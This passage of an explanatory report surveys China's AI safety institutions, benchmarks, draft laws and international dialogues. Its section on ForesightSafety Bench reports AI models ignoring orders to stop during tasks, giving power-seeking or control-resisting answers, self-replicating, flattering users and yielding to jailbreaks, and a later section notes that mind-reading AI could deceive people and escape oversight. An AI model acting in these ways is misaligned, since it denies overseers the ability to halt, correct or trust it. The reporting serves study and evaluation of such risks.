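In both reports, the laboratory's own researchers chose the tests and interpreted the scores, and in 2025 they also set the thresholds and assigned the zones. The researchers call for outside expertise on the red line for hacking, but this leaves open who would appoint the experts and what would happen if they disagreed. A developer that adopted the framework would presumably judge its own models, as Western companies do under their policies.

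The framework is a voluntary example for developers to follow. The laboratory has no power to hold back a model from Alibaba or DeepSeek, even if it places that model in the yellow zone. Zhou's page at Tsinghua University describes the 2025 report (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but doesn't name any. Adoption by those institutions wouldn't oblige Chinese companies to use the report's methods. In 2026 Zhou complained that companies add guardrails late, which suggests that many had not taken up the approach.

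In November 2026, staff at Concordia AI and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models, produced a later framework, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It covers open-weight models, which fit the zones least well. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is not among the contributors.

The laboratory's independence is also open to question, because it builds models, has a mission to support Chinese industry and answers to the state. The published results don't show obvious favouritism. A Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, had the worst safety score on CyBench in 2025. In 2026, American models were the best at hacking, but an American model also best resisted bad habits, and a ByteDance model was the most effective at influencing votes.

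Bias could still affect what the laboratory chooses to test. None of its own models is among the 18 in the first report or the 13 in the second, so neither report shows how it would treat a model it wanted to release. It has also never had to announce that a leading Chinese model was in the red zone, which would test its independence much more than the verdicts so far. Outsiders can check part of the work by running CyBench with the same Inspect software and comparing scores. They can't check the position of the yellow lines in the same way, because the researchers have not published a calculation deriving the score of 0.6 from a given amount of harm.

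## What have Beijing's AI academy and safety institutes done?

Beijing's city government backs two institutions that work on AI safety. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), founded in 2018, mainly develops AI. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), founded in 2024, specialises in safety, ethics and governance. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the ethical principles that BAAI released in 2019 and is Beijing-AISI's founding dean.

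### The academy and its principles

Beijing's science commission and the government of Haidian, the city's university district, set up BAAI with support from the science ministry, universities and companies, according to ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019). Its job was to carry out the city's AI plan, and DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* notes that it receives government money and data for this. Xinhua's *Beijing to support 100 AI talents each year* (2019) reported that BAAI planned to support 100 scientists a year in its first years, with more than 500,000 yuan (about $74,800) each. This would total more than 50 million yuan a year for all kinds of AI research, many times what the two early national grant calls offered for safety.

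The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* on 25 May 2019. Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed them, as did two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance whose members included Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. Some of the 15 clauses were unusual for their time. One called for cooperation to avoid a "malicious AI race". Another, written more than three years before ChatGPT's release, encouraged research on the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence.

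The endorsers took on few duties that an outsider could check. Under the principles, developers should make AI more reliable and controllable and take "concrete actions" against its risks, and users should be able to withdraw their data when something unexpected happens. But the document is a self-described initiative with no deadlines, audits or penalties. A company could satisfy the clause on superintelligence by encouraging research by others. Under another clause, governance should match AI's stage of development so that it doesn't hinder proper use, which a reluctant company could cite as an excuse. A commentary in TechNode (2019) called the principles a step in the right direction but not enough.

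### The 2021 article on general AI

In 2021, Huang Tiejun, now BAAI's chairman, and Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory, published *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* with five colleagues. They attributed the risks to models that nobody can interpret, failures in algorithms and hardware, and an "autonomous consciousness" that people can't control. They proposed assessing an AGI by its abilities, motives and behaviour. They also recommended that developers make models interpretable and strictly limit their basic values during research, then select the system's motives and give it human values when it is in use.

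The article is weak on how to do this. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a sympathetic but critical essay, finds it "conceptually confused" in places. Huang, Gao and their colleagues suggest evolutionary algorithms, which improve a program by repeated variation and selection, as a feasible way to instil human values. In the next paragraph they call this extremely difficult and say that only a computer copy of a whole human brain would work. They also use "consciousness" to mean both something an AGI needs in order to learn efficiently and something that lets it escape control. The article is better evidence that senior Chinese scientists took the problem seriously in 2021 than that they had a plan for it.

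Huang has not settled on a policy either. In 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter asking for a six-month pause on models more powerful than GPT-4. By 2025 he was arguing for faster work on defences without slowing capabilities. He has also asked for as much investment in managing risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen.

### Safety work at BAAI since 2023

BAAI's annual conference included a forum on AI safety in both 2023 and 2024. IAPS lists Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind among the foreign speakers. BAAI is closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. These sessions may have been more useful than another technical paper to Chinese researchers who rarely met Western specialists.

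BAAI itself has mostly tested what models can do. In September 2025 its FlagEval team published *FlagEval Findings Report* (Qin, Yue and colleagues, 2025), which evaluates reasoning models on text and image questions that a computer can mark. The team hoped the results would also help with "risk control and behavioral monitoring". In May 2026, BAAI and six or more partners, including Peking University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, released FlagSafe, a platform more directly focused on safety. According to Taibo's *Zhiyuan FlagSafe platform officially released* (2026), it brings together research on attacking models, defending them and explaining their inner workings. Because FlagSafe pools projects from many institutions, it is better evidence of BAAI's ability to organise other researchers than of how much safety research its own staff do.

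A month later, BAAI opened its 2026 conference with new models and four AI agents. One helps doctors read heart scans. Another, AREX, is meant to handle scientific research from literature review to finished paper, according to a Xinhua-run newspaper. Logogram concludes that BAAI "has not been a major producer" of safety research, despite Huang's remarks about shields, and little in BAAI's record for 2025 and 2026 contradicts this.

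### Zeng Yi's institutes

Zeng runs several organisations with overlapping staff. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists him as head of Beijing-AISI, the Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, and the Center for Long-term AI. His brain-inspired AI laboratory is at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a November 2026 World Internet Conference report he led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also listed him at Renmin University.

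These names largely refer to one research group, which has separate names for its city-backed institute, its laboratory status and its work on ethics, so counting each name as a separate safety institute would overstate the number in China. Of the 21 people who wrote Beijing-AISI's main evaluation paper in 2026, 19 listed both Beijing-AISI and the key laboratory as affiliations, and 18 listed the brain-inspired laboratory. Some outsiders also take part. Yaodong Yang, whose Peking University group developed Safe RLHF, appeared on a slide at Beijing-AISI's launch as part of its "core research forces".

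Beijing Normal University describes Beijing-AISI as a "new type of research and development institution" supervised by the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology, which mainly deals with local industry. That term is a Chinese policy category for research bodies that can take several legal forms and have more freedom over money and hiring than traditional state institutes. Beijing-AISI therefore has official backing from the city, but not from the national regulator.

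Beijing-AISI's founders seem to have wanted it to have a national role. Elmgren and Guest's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* described Beijing and Shanghai as competing in 2024 to have their local bodies promoted to that role. Beijing-AISI had chosen an abbreviation that matched those of the foreign institutes, and in October 2024 it hosted a meeting with the British institute. Four months later, the national role went to CnAISDA, a network of institutions.

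### A test with 94 kinds of risk

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from American and Chinese developers. Its 94 risk categories include hate speech, privacy, robots, environmental damage, fraud in particular industries, and AI that threatens human survival. For many categories, researchers wrote the first test cases, a strong model produced variations on them, and people screened the results. For others, the researchers reused existing tests.

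GPT-4o judged most of the answers, and each category's score is the share of cases in which the model did something unsafe. To test for hidden motives, the team compared a model's normal answers with its answers under pressure. In the flattery test, for example, they added a line in which the user claims to believe a wrong answer. They also repeated some tests with five jailbreak prompts from a public collection.

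The table gives some of the results as percentages, where lower is safer. "Ignored orders to stop" comes from long tasks in which the model had a strong incentive to finish. The last two columns come from the test of catastrophic risks.

| Model | Harmful content, plain request | Harmful content, jailbreak | Ignored orders to stop | Sought power or resisted control | Average, catastrophic risks |
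|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 5 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | – | – | 100 | 0.0 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 2.3 | 3.5 | 100 | 10.0 | 29.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 11.7 | 45.3 | 100 | 6.7 | 36.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.3 | 9.6 | 33 | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 17 | 93.3 | 67.5 |

Most models did well on ordinary harmful content and much worse on the catastrophic risks. Tong and colleagues suggest that developers have trained against familiar dangers and that models have learned to avoid suspicious words without understanding the consequences of their actions.

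The two columns on control give very different results. GPT-5.2 ignored every order to stop but never gave a power-seeking answer, while Doubao usually stopped but failed 93 per cent of the questions about power and control. One likely reason is that the catastrophic-risk test asks about imagined scenarios, so it measures what a model writes rather than what it does in a task. The test's self-replication score, on which GPT-4o failed every case, has the same limitation. Fudan's researchers, by contrast, counted a success only when a working copy was running. The samples are also small. Most of the power-seeking and self-replication scores differ by multiples of about 3.3 points, which implies around 30 cases each.

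Tong and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a version of V3.2 built for long reasoning. It was far easier to jailbreak than the original, which they take as evidence that training a model hard for one ability can make it less safe. The results on harmful content fit that explanation, but Speciale did better than the original on catastrophic risks, with a self-replication score of 10 per cent against the original's 83. Tong and colleagues also write that power-seeking grows at an accelerating rate as models gain autonomy, but they can't establish this by comparing finished models that differ in many other ways.

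Some scores seem to result from faults in the test. For "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising work that people can't easily check, the team used GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with four options each. Fourteen of the 21 models with a score had violation rates between 74 and 79 per cent. Random guessing would give 75 per cent, so either the marking went wrong or the score has little to do with oversight. The jailbreak results are doubtful too. On science questions, Kimi K2.5 gave restricted content 27 per cent of the time when the team asked plainly and 6 per cent when they used a jailbreak. The model had probably learned to recognise well-known jailbreak prompts and refuse them, so a low score here doesn't mean a new attack would fail.

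The wide coverage is still useful because it can reveal neglected problems, such as models that won't stop. The individual numbers need checking before anyone uses them to decide whether to release a model.

### Zeng's case for machines with a self

Zeng believes most current alignment work has the wrong starting point. In *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society*, Zeng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) call alignment through human feedback "very misleading". Drawing on the Ming-dynasty philosopher Wang Yangming, they say that an untrained model contains neither good nor evil, and that training on human data puts both into it. Human feedback is then supposed to teach the model to know good from evil, but they argue that knowing requires understanding, and understanding requires thinking. Citing Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", they conclude that a machine without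 a sense of self can only process information.

Their alternative draws on the evolution of morality. Mammals first cared for their young, then extended that care to mates, relatives and larger groups, helped by feelings such as anxiety at separation and pleasure in approval. Zeng and colleagues want AI systems to have comparable capacities: self-awareness, an ability to work out what others think and want, and empathy. A system that understood harm and cared about it might still act well in situations that a list of prohibitions doesn't cover. This is why Zeng treats ethics and brain-inspired design as part of safety engineering.

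He proposes that people keep the final decision and that automated tools look for places where the system's values differ from theirs, rather than relying on the machine's good nature alone. Zeng and colleagues expect humans and very advanced AI to shape their shared values together, and they make the less familiar claim that human values must change as well. The 2019 principles already called this relationship "Optimizing Symbiosis".

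The proposal may add to the danger it is meant to reduce. Zeng and colleagues concede that an AI good at reading other minds could use that skill to deceive people and escape oversight. Huang, Gao and their co-authors had listed autonomous consciousness as a source of risk, while Zeng wants to build self-awareness as a foundation for safety. Logogram reports that Zhang Bo, a founder of AI research at Tsinghua, has speculated that full alignment with humans would need self-awareness but considers this unnecessary, because machine intelligence need not resemble ours. Empathy also does not guarantee good conduct, since people who have it still harm outsiders to help their own group.

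If human values change alongside the machine's, it also becomes harder to tell whether people who come to agree with an AI system have learned from it or been manipulated by it. An overseer needs some standard outside the relationship to tell the difference. Zeng and colleagues want fixed ethical red lines, which would help, but the values behind those lines would then not adapt.

### What reaches national policy

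Both institutions have good access to officials. Beijing's mayor spoke at the opening of BAAI's 2025 conference, according to Beijing Daily's *BAAI Conference 2025 Opens, Yin Yong Attends and Delivers Remarks* (2025). Zeng sits on a national committee on AI governance and has served on the United Nations' advisory body on AI. The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, funded the project on AI security strategy that produced the 2021 article, so the article's ideas could reach policymakers from the start. Gao has since returned to its threefold analysis of risk.

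A decision that these people changed is much harder to find. The best candidate is the set of national AI principles that followed the Beijing ones within weeks. DigiChina's *Translation* shows that they also call for AI to conform to human values and promote harmony between people and machines. But both texts contain the phrase "community of common destiny", which is common in Chinese diplomacy, so some of the likeness may come from official language that all the drafters used. The Carnegie Endowment tentatively interpreted a 2025 speech by Xi as a sign that the experts behind CnAISDA might be influencing China's leaders, but that group extends well beyond Beijing's institutes.

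Zeng's profile abroad is a poor measure of his influence in China. In April 2026 he spoke about existential risk at a meeting that Senator Bernie Sanders chaired on Capitol Hill, according to Tsinghua's governance institute (I-AIIG, 2026). In China, the working group that drafts AI safety standards has more direct power over what companies must do, and its chair and vice-chairs all come from institutions other than BAAI and Beijing-AISI.

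## What do the university institutes for governance and international security do?

Several universities and state think tanks employ scholars who study AI as a problem of law, diplomacy or military strategy. They write reports, host meetings with foreigners and advise officials, but they don't train or test models. The best measure of their work is therefore whether officials take up their ideas.

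Some scholars sit on advisory committees, such as the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which wrote the 2019 national principles. Others send reports to government departments, help draft rules, or write model laws that they hope officials will borrow from. Outsiders can see who sits on a committee, but reports to officials are usually confidential, and ministries rarely say whose drafts they used.

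### Four institutes and their arguments

Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who chairs that expert committee, also heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute mostly brings people together. In February 2025 it helped organise an official side event at the AI summit in Paris, attended by more than 60 specialists. Xue used the event to introduce foreign researchers to CnAISDA, which Tsinghua helps run, according to the institute's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). In 2026 he spoke at Concordia AI's safety forum in Shanghai, whose topics included open-weight models and AI that improves itself, according to AI Safety in China.

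Xue is best known for advocating "agile governance", which his committee made the last of its eight principles. It responds to the Collingridge dilemma, which Procuratorate Daily's *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (2026) explains. A government can easily steer a new technology at first, but can't yet foresee the harm. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has spread and is hard to steer. An agile regulator issues narrow rules early and revises them often. This suits chatbots, where officials can see a mistake and correct it, but it suits catastrophic risks less well, because the regulator learns from failures and the first failure might be beyond repair.

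Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) deals with war and diplomacy. Its founding chair, Fu Ying, is a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who also chaired the national legislature's foreign affairs committee, according to the biographical note in Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*. The centre published a glossary of AI risks in March 2025. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) covers four meetings with European experts. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays published in June 2026, discusses AI safety, military AI and disinformation.

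In the opening essay, Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, argues that rivalry makes cooperation on safety more necessary. She reasons that as AI systems become more autonomous and opaque, a government under cyberattack will find it harder to tell whether the cause is a malfunction, an accident that got out of hand or a deliberate strike. If it already distrusts its rival, it may assume the worst and retaliate. She argues that China and the United States therefore need to set up ways to talk about major AI incidents before one happens, discuss safety testing together and adopt measures to build confidence in military AI. Xiao concludes that Washington must stop treating China only as a rival.

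The first half of Xiao's argument is stronger than the second. A hotline helps only if each government believes the other, and Xiao asks for no change in Beijing that would make its statements easier to verify. Qi Haotian, another contributor to the collection, is more pessimistic. Qi writes that each country hopes to use AI to shift the military balance in its own favour, not just preserve its position. Reassurance alone would therefore not end the competition.

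Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, in Shanghai, mainly publishes short commentaries on current events. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced that report to Chinese readers and asked whether the world had become safer since the previous edition. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in May 2026, a commentary from the centre argued that people should not judge the meeting by whether it settled any dispute. It expected competition over AI to last for years, so it recommended that the two governments first develop a shared idea of what neither may do, then a habit of talking that continues through new disputes, and leave agreements for later. This is a sensible warning against expecting too much, but failure is hard to define if continuing to talk counts as success.

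The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) is a state think tank with close links to the Ministry of State Security. Li Yan, who directs its institute for technology and cyber security, gave an interview in 2025 that AI Safety in China summarised. Li saw a global danger that people could lose control of advanced AI that teaches itself, and another that great powers could misjudge each other because the technology increases uncertainty. Without ways to manage a crisis, such misjudgements could grow into a confrontation that nobody can stop. Li blamed the United States for much of this, accusing it of waging a "tech war" as it once did against the Soviet Union and Japan, and of loosening rules at home while organising a small bloc of allies abroad. But Li concluded that balancing security and development is a problem for every country.

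About a year later the security minister, Chen Yixin, left loss of control off the list of AI risks in an essay, though the think tank closest to his ministry had put it first. Chen may have read Li's work and disagreed, or he may have left the subject to other agencies, but the think tank's close ties were not enough to get the idea into the essay.

### The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue

Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have held a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, between experts who don't formally represent their governments. Fu Ying started it with John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) describes the first three rounds, held in Beijing, in Munich and online. Two private foundations, Berggruen and Minderoo, provided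 money, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. There had been 14 rounds by June 2026.

The experts began the talks by discussing how autonomous weapons identify targets, whether they can comply with international law, and what data they are trained on. The South China Morning Post reported that the experts also considered which targets and data should be off limits. They worked through hypothetical cases because there were few real ones. *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024) mentions autonomous weapons, AI in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle.

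Both teams soon found they were using the same words differently, so they set up a working group on terminology. By April 2024 the group had reached consensus on 25 terms but still disagreed about the difference between an autonomous system and an intelligent one. That matters for arms control because a ban on "autonomous" weapons means little if each side defines the word differently. Brookings (2024) published the first glossary that August and has since added ten terms. Each country's experts wrote their own list, so "consensus" doesn't mean a single shared definition. Dong Ting of Tsinghua told China Daily that another aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

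American and Chinese members have also published together, for example in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson). One weakness, according to a commentary in China-US Focus, is that most people in such dialogues come from foreign policy or the military and few from the AI industry, so the technical side of safety gets less attention.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The dialogue may have contributed to this agreement. Its members had stressed the human role in crises for years, and Xiao and Zhu say that both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to their governments.

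Nobody has shown that the principle reached the nuclear agreement through the dialogue. The United States' 2022 nuclear policy review had already committed it to keeping a human "in the loop", so Washington did not need to get the principle from the dialogue. According to an account in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Biden's officials pushed hard to get AI onto the leaders' agenda, and China at first rebuffed them. The account says Beijing changed its mind when it saw that the world expected both powers to lead and that it would give up little by talking. This is one side's recollection and concerns AI in general, but it describes pressure from officials, not advice from experts. Sun Chenghao of CISS, who had good reason to claim some credit, recounts the nuclear agreement in the 2026 collection without crediting the dialogue.

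Xiao and Zhu's forecast also counts against a strong claim. In April 2024 they expected the first official talks on AI to avoid military questions. Seven months later the two presidents made a statement on the most sensitive military question. Five years of expert meetings also hadn't prepared the governments well for the official talks, which took place in May 2024. Ryan Hass, a Brookings scholar in the dialogue, calls those talks "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). Each side had arrived with a different idea of the agenda.

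The American participant David Edelman makes a more modest case in the same discussion. He says busy officials can't spend a hundred hours on one problem, so outsiders explore where the two countries' policies might overlap, and governments can use the results or deny any connection with them. That deniability lets participants speak frankly, but it also means that even real influence would leave little evidence. The record supports, at most, the conclusion that the dialogue kept the idea of human control familiar to people in both capitals.

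Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. He suggests that the two countries divide the process leading to a launch into steps and decide which ones can use AI. A model that sorts satellite pictures doesn't make the launch decision, but a false alarm from it could still push a president towards launching. The 2024 statement doesn't say how to treat such a case.

### The scholars' draft laws

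China regulates AI through many separate rules and has no single AI law. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards one, according to DigiChina, and legal scholars began writing their own drafts. The table compares the four main drafts, using descriptions from Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* and Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉* (2026).

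| Scholars' home institution | First published | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) | 2023 | A dedicated AI regulator, licences for high-risk activities and separate duties for foundation models |
| China University of Political Science and Law | 2024 | Rules that vary with risk, stronger governance of advanced AI and fuller rules on liability |
| Nanjing University | April 2026 | A short "basic law" that leaves the details to later rules |
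| Zhejiang University | October 2026 | Specific user rights, fewer duplicate checks and lighter burdens on small firms |

None of these drafts has legal force. The CASS draft would give the state the most power over advanced models. It would place separate duties on developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build products, and those duties would apply before anyone turned a model into a chatbot. A licensing scheme would also let officials refuse permission in advance. One early draft, in CSET's English translation, requires developers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision, but only encourages them to build limits on illegal use into their products. AI Safety in China reported that a 2025 update to one expert draft added protection for whistleblowers, who could be the first to know that a company had ignored a dangerous test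 result.

The Nanjing draft is 13 pages long, while the first two are about 30 pages each. It bans some uses, including terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and lists others as high-risk. One high-risk group covers systems whose capabilities, such as "social mobilization" and spreading material on a large scale, could cause systemic harm. The Shanghai AI Laboratory concentrates on different dangerous capabilities, like hacking and self-replication. A model that was good at finding software flaws might not fall under the Nanjing draft's clause until somebody used it in a sensitive setting. The draft's lead author, Chen Kun, wants three more laws in addition to the basic one, including one on risk, which would be the natural place for rules on frontier models.

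The lead drafters of the first two proposals, Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, published their views in *Science* in 2025 with colleagues including staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek. They praised China for regulating services offered to the public while exempting research and the open release of models, but acknowledged that this exemption could allow "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models. They recommended more caution with frontier models and asked Chinese developers for better evidence that their safety measures work, but did not call for an end to the exemption.

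Official support for a single AI law has fluctuated. When the wording of the legislative plans changed in 2025, many observers thought the law had stalled. Zhang argued in two newspaper essays, which AI Safety in China covered, that the government had not given up and was moving towards changes across the whole legal system. In April 2026, two articles in state media said that conditions were not ripe for a unified law, or that passing one was inadvisable. A month later, the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive" legislation on AI's healthy development, while the national legislature listed the subject among projects to consider when circumstances allowed.

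On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, promised faster work on a "foundational, comprehensive" AI law, along with other laws for data, computing power, algorithms and important uses. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no unified national AI law. The government also has not published its own bill to compare with the scholars' drafts.

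### Do the experts change policy?

The planning agency's design resembles Chen Kun's, with one foundational law and more specific ones around it. This is the best evidence that scholars influenced the AI law, but it is weak. The State Council's plan had the same broad structure in May, only a month after the Nanjing draft appeared, and officials normally work on such plans for longer than that. Chen Kun had argued for several parallel laws the year before, so officials could have heard the idea earlier. They could also have thought of it themselves, since China already regulates AI piece by piece and adding a short general law would change the existing rules least.

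Cause and effect are also hard to separate when scholars agree with the government. In a Legal Daily interview, published in English by China Daily as *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), Zhi Zhenfeng of CASS said China should keep making rules for particular sectors and pass a comprehensive law once conditions are right. Officials have followed this approach for years. Zhi may have persuaded them, or he may equally be explaining a choice they had already made.

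According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (September 2025), the government became much more cautious about AI rules after an early wave of enthusiasm, and the academic debate carried on with little effect. The CAC preferred to work through TC260, whose technical framework it could update every year without passing a law. Comprehensive legislation officially became a priority again in 2026, which weakens part of this account. But pressure for it also came from outside academia. In *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls for China to clarify its laws* (2026), the journalist Phoebe Zhang describes pressure from the growing number of disputes reaching the courts.

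The sceptics have a stronger case on specific proposals. More than three years after the CASS scholars suggested a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI, the government has adopted neither. The experts with the clearest influence are those who take part in official drafting, as Xue's committee did in 2019 and TC260's working group does now. Other scholars supply arguments and ready-made wording, which officials can use when they want to act but are free to ignore.

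Even the scholars are not pushing very hard for rules on advanced models. Zhi's priorities for the next three to five years are access to data and computing power, stronger legal backing for registration and security assessments, clear liability, and international rules. Zhi does not list catastrophic risk, though tougher security assessments could cover it. The Zhejiang draft responds to companies' complaints about too many approvals before launch, and a licence for the most capable models would add another approval.

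## Does China have an AI safety institute?

China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutions, and its main job is to represent China in talks with foreign institutes. The United Kingdom and the United States each announced a public institute in November 2023 to test the most capable AI models, but CnAISDA does not test models.

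### What the British and American institutes do

The British institute has since become the AI Security Institute, and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The British institute had a budget of £50 million a year (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, according to *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study based on dozens of interviews.

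| Function | British and American institutes | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test companies' models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack | Runs no tests, though several members do |
| Research | Develop methods such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Presents its members' work |
| Standards | Help to develop common ways of measuring risk | Promotes common standards, but TC260 writes China's |
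| International contact | Meet foreign institutes and take part in joint tests | Its main activity |

CAISI can't block a release either. Asia Society's mid-2026 briefing *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes it as an adviser that works through voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI. So CnAISDA is not unusual in having no legal power over companies. The bigger difference is that CAISI has its own testers, who deal with the companies regularly.

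### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. The official list of events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit as Xi Jinping's special envoy, though Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes his delegation as low-key.

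The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety first, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". Singer and colleagues think the reordering was deliberate, meant to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home. The organisers may also have avoided "network" to prevent confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. But they didn't use the English name consistently. Fu Ying, the former vice-minister who became CnAISDA's main public champion, called it a "Network" in an English newspaper article that week, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance called it the "China AI Development and Safety Association". Some of these differences may simply come from having several translators.

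The two versions of the founding statement differ as well. The English text proposes "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warning but doesn't mention thresholds. Thresholds are a stronger commitment because somebody has to decide in advance how much danger is too much. Both versions say the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. That is awkward for a country with so many open-weight models, which Fu defended in the same newspaper article. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems.

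CnAISDA has eight founding members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). CCID, which belongs to the industry ministry, is unusual among them because it has little connection with AI. It coordinates more than 20 other organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services, or to represent development interests among so many safety specialists.

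The CAC, which enforces the rules, and TC260, which writes the standards, are not members of CnAISDA. However, Zhou Bowen, who chairs TC260's AI safety working group, is one of CnAISDA's leaders. Beijing-AISI is not a member either, but its dean, Zeng Yi, takes part through the Institute of Automation.

The network uses Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its best-known figures come from the university. One is Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. At the 2024 World AI Conference, he said of advanced AI that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Another is Xue Lan, who advises the State Council.

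The government's role is less clear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had government support. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues named the state planning agency as a possible sponsor. The next month Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at that agency, became the first official to publicly confirm government support, according to Concordia AI. His statement makes the agency's sponsorship more likely, but doesn't establish who, if anyone, supervises the network.

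### Why a network and not an agency?

One practical reason Chinese experts wanted an institute was that foreign institutes had begun to meet without them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their institutes. The new international network held its first meeting in San Francisco that November. China was not among its ten members, although some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals. DigiChina could not establish whether the organisers had kept China out or whether China had no institute to send.

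Chinese speakers at BAAI's conference in Beijing in June 2024 welcomed the idea of a national AI safety institute when the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it. A month later the Party leadership called for a system to supervise AI *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), which many observers took as a sign that an institute was coming. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become that institute.

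Singer and colleagues argue that a network spared the government from choosing between them and let China join the international talks without imposing safety tests on companies that it wanted to grow quickly. There were precedents in Canada, France and India, which had each divided the work among existing organisations. The explanation fits the rivalry between the two cities, but it may have mattered just as much that a network needs very little money and takes no powers away from any ministry.

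### What has it done since?

CnAISDA's first major public activity after Paris was a three-hour plenary on development and safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. Participants included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered the warning significant because of CAICT's official role. A new version of the Chinese industry's voluntary safety commitments was also released at the plenary, with an added promise to take part in international discussions.

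Three months later the network still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese, AI Frontiers reported. It was not set up to do much independent research, testing or policy work.

China kept a lower profile at the next global summit, in India in February 2026. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* says China sent a smaller delegation than it had to Paris and made fewer speeches and announcements, though it suggests the timing may have been one reason.

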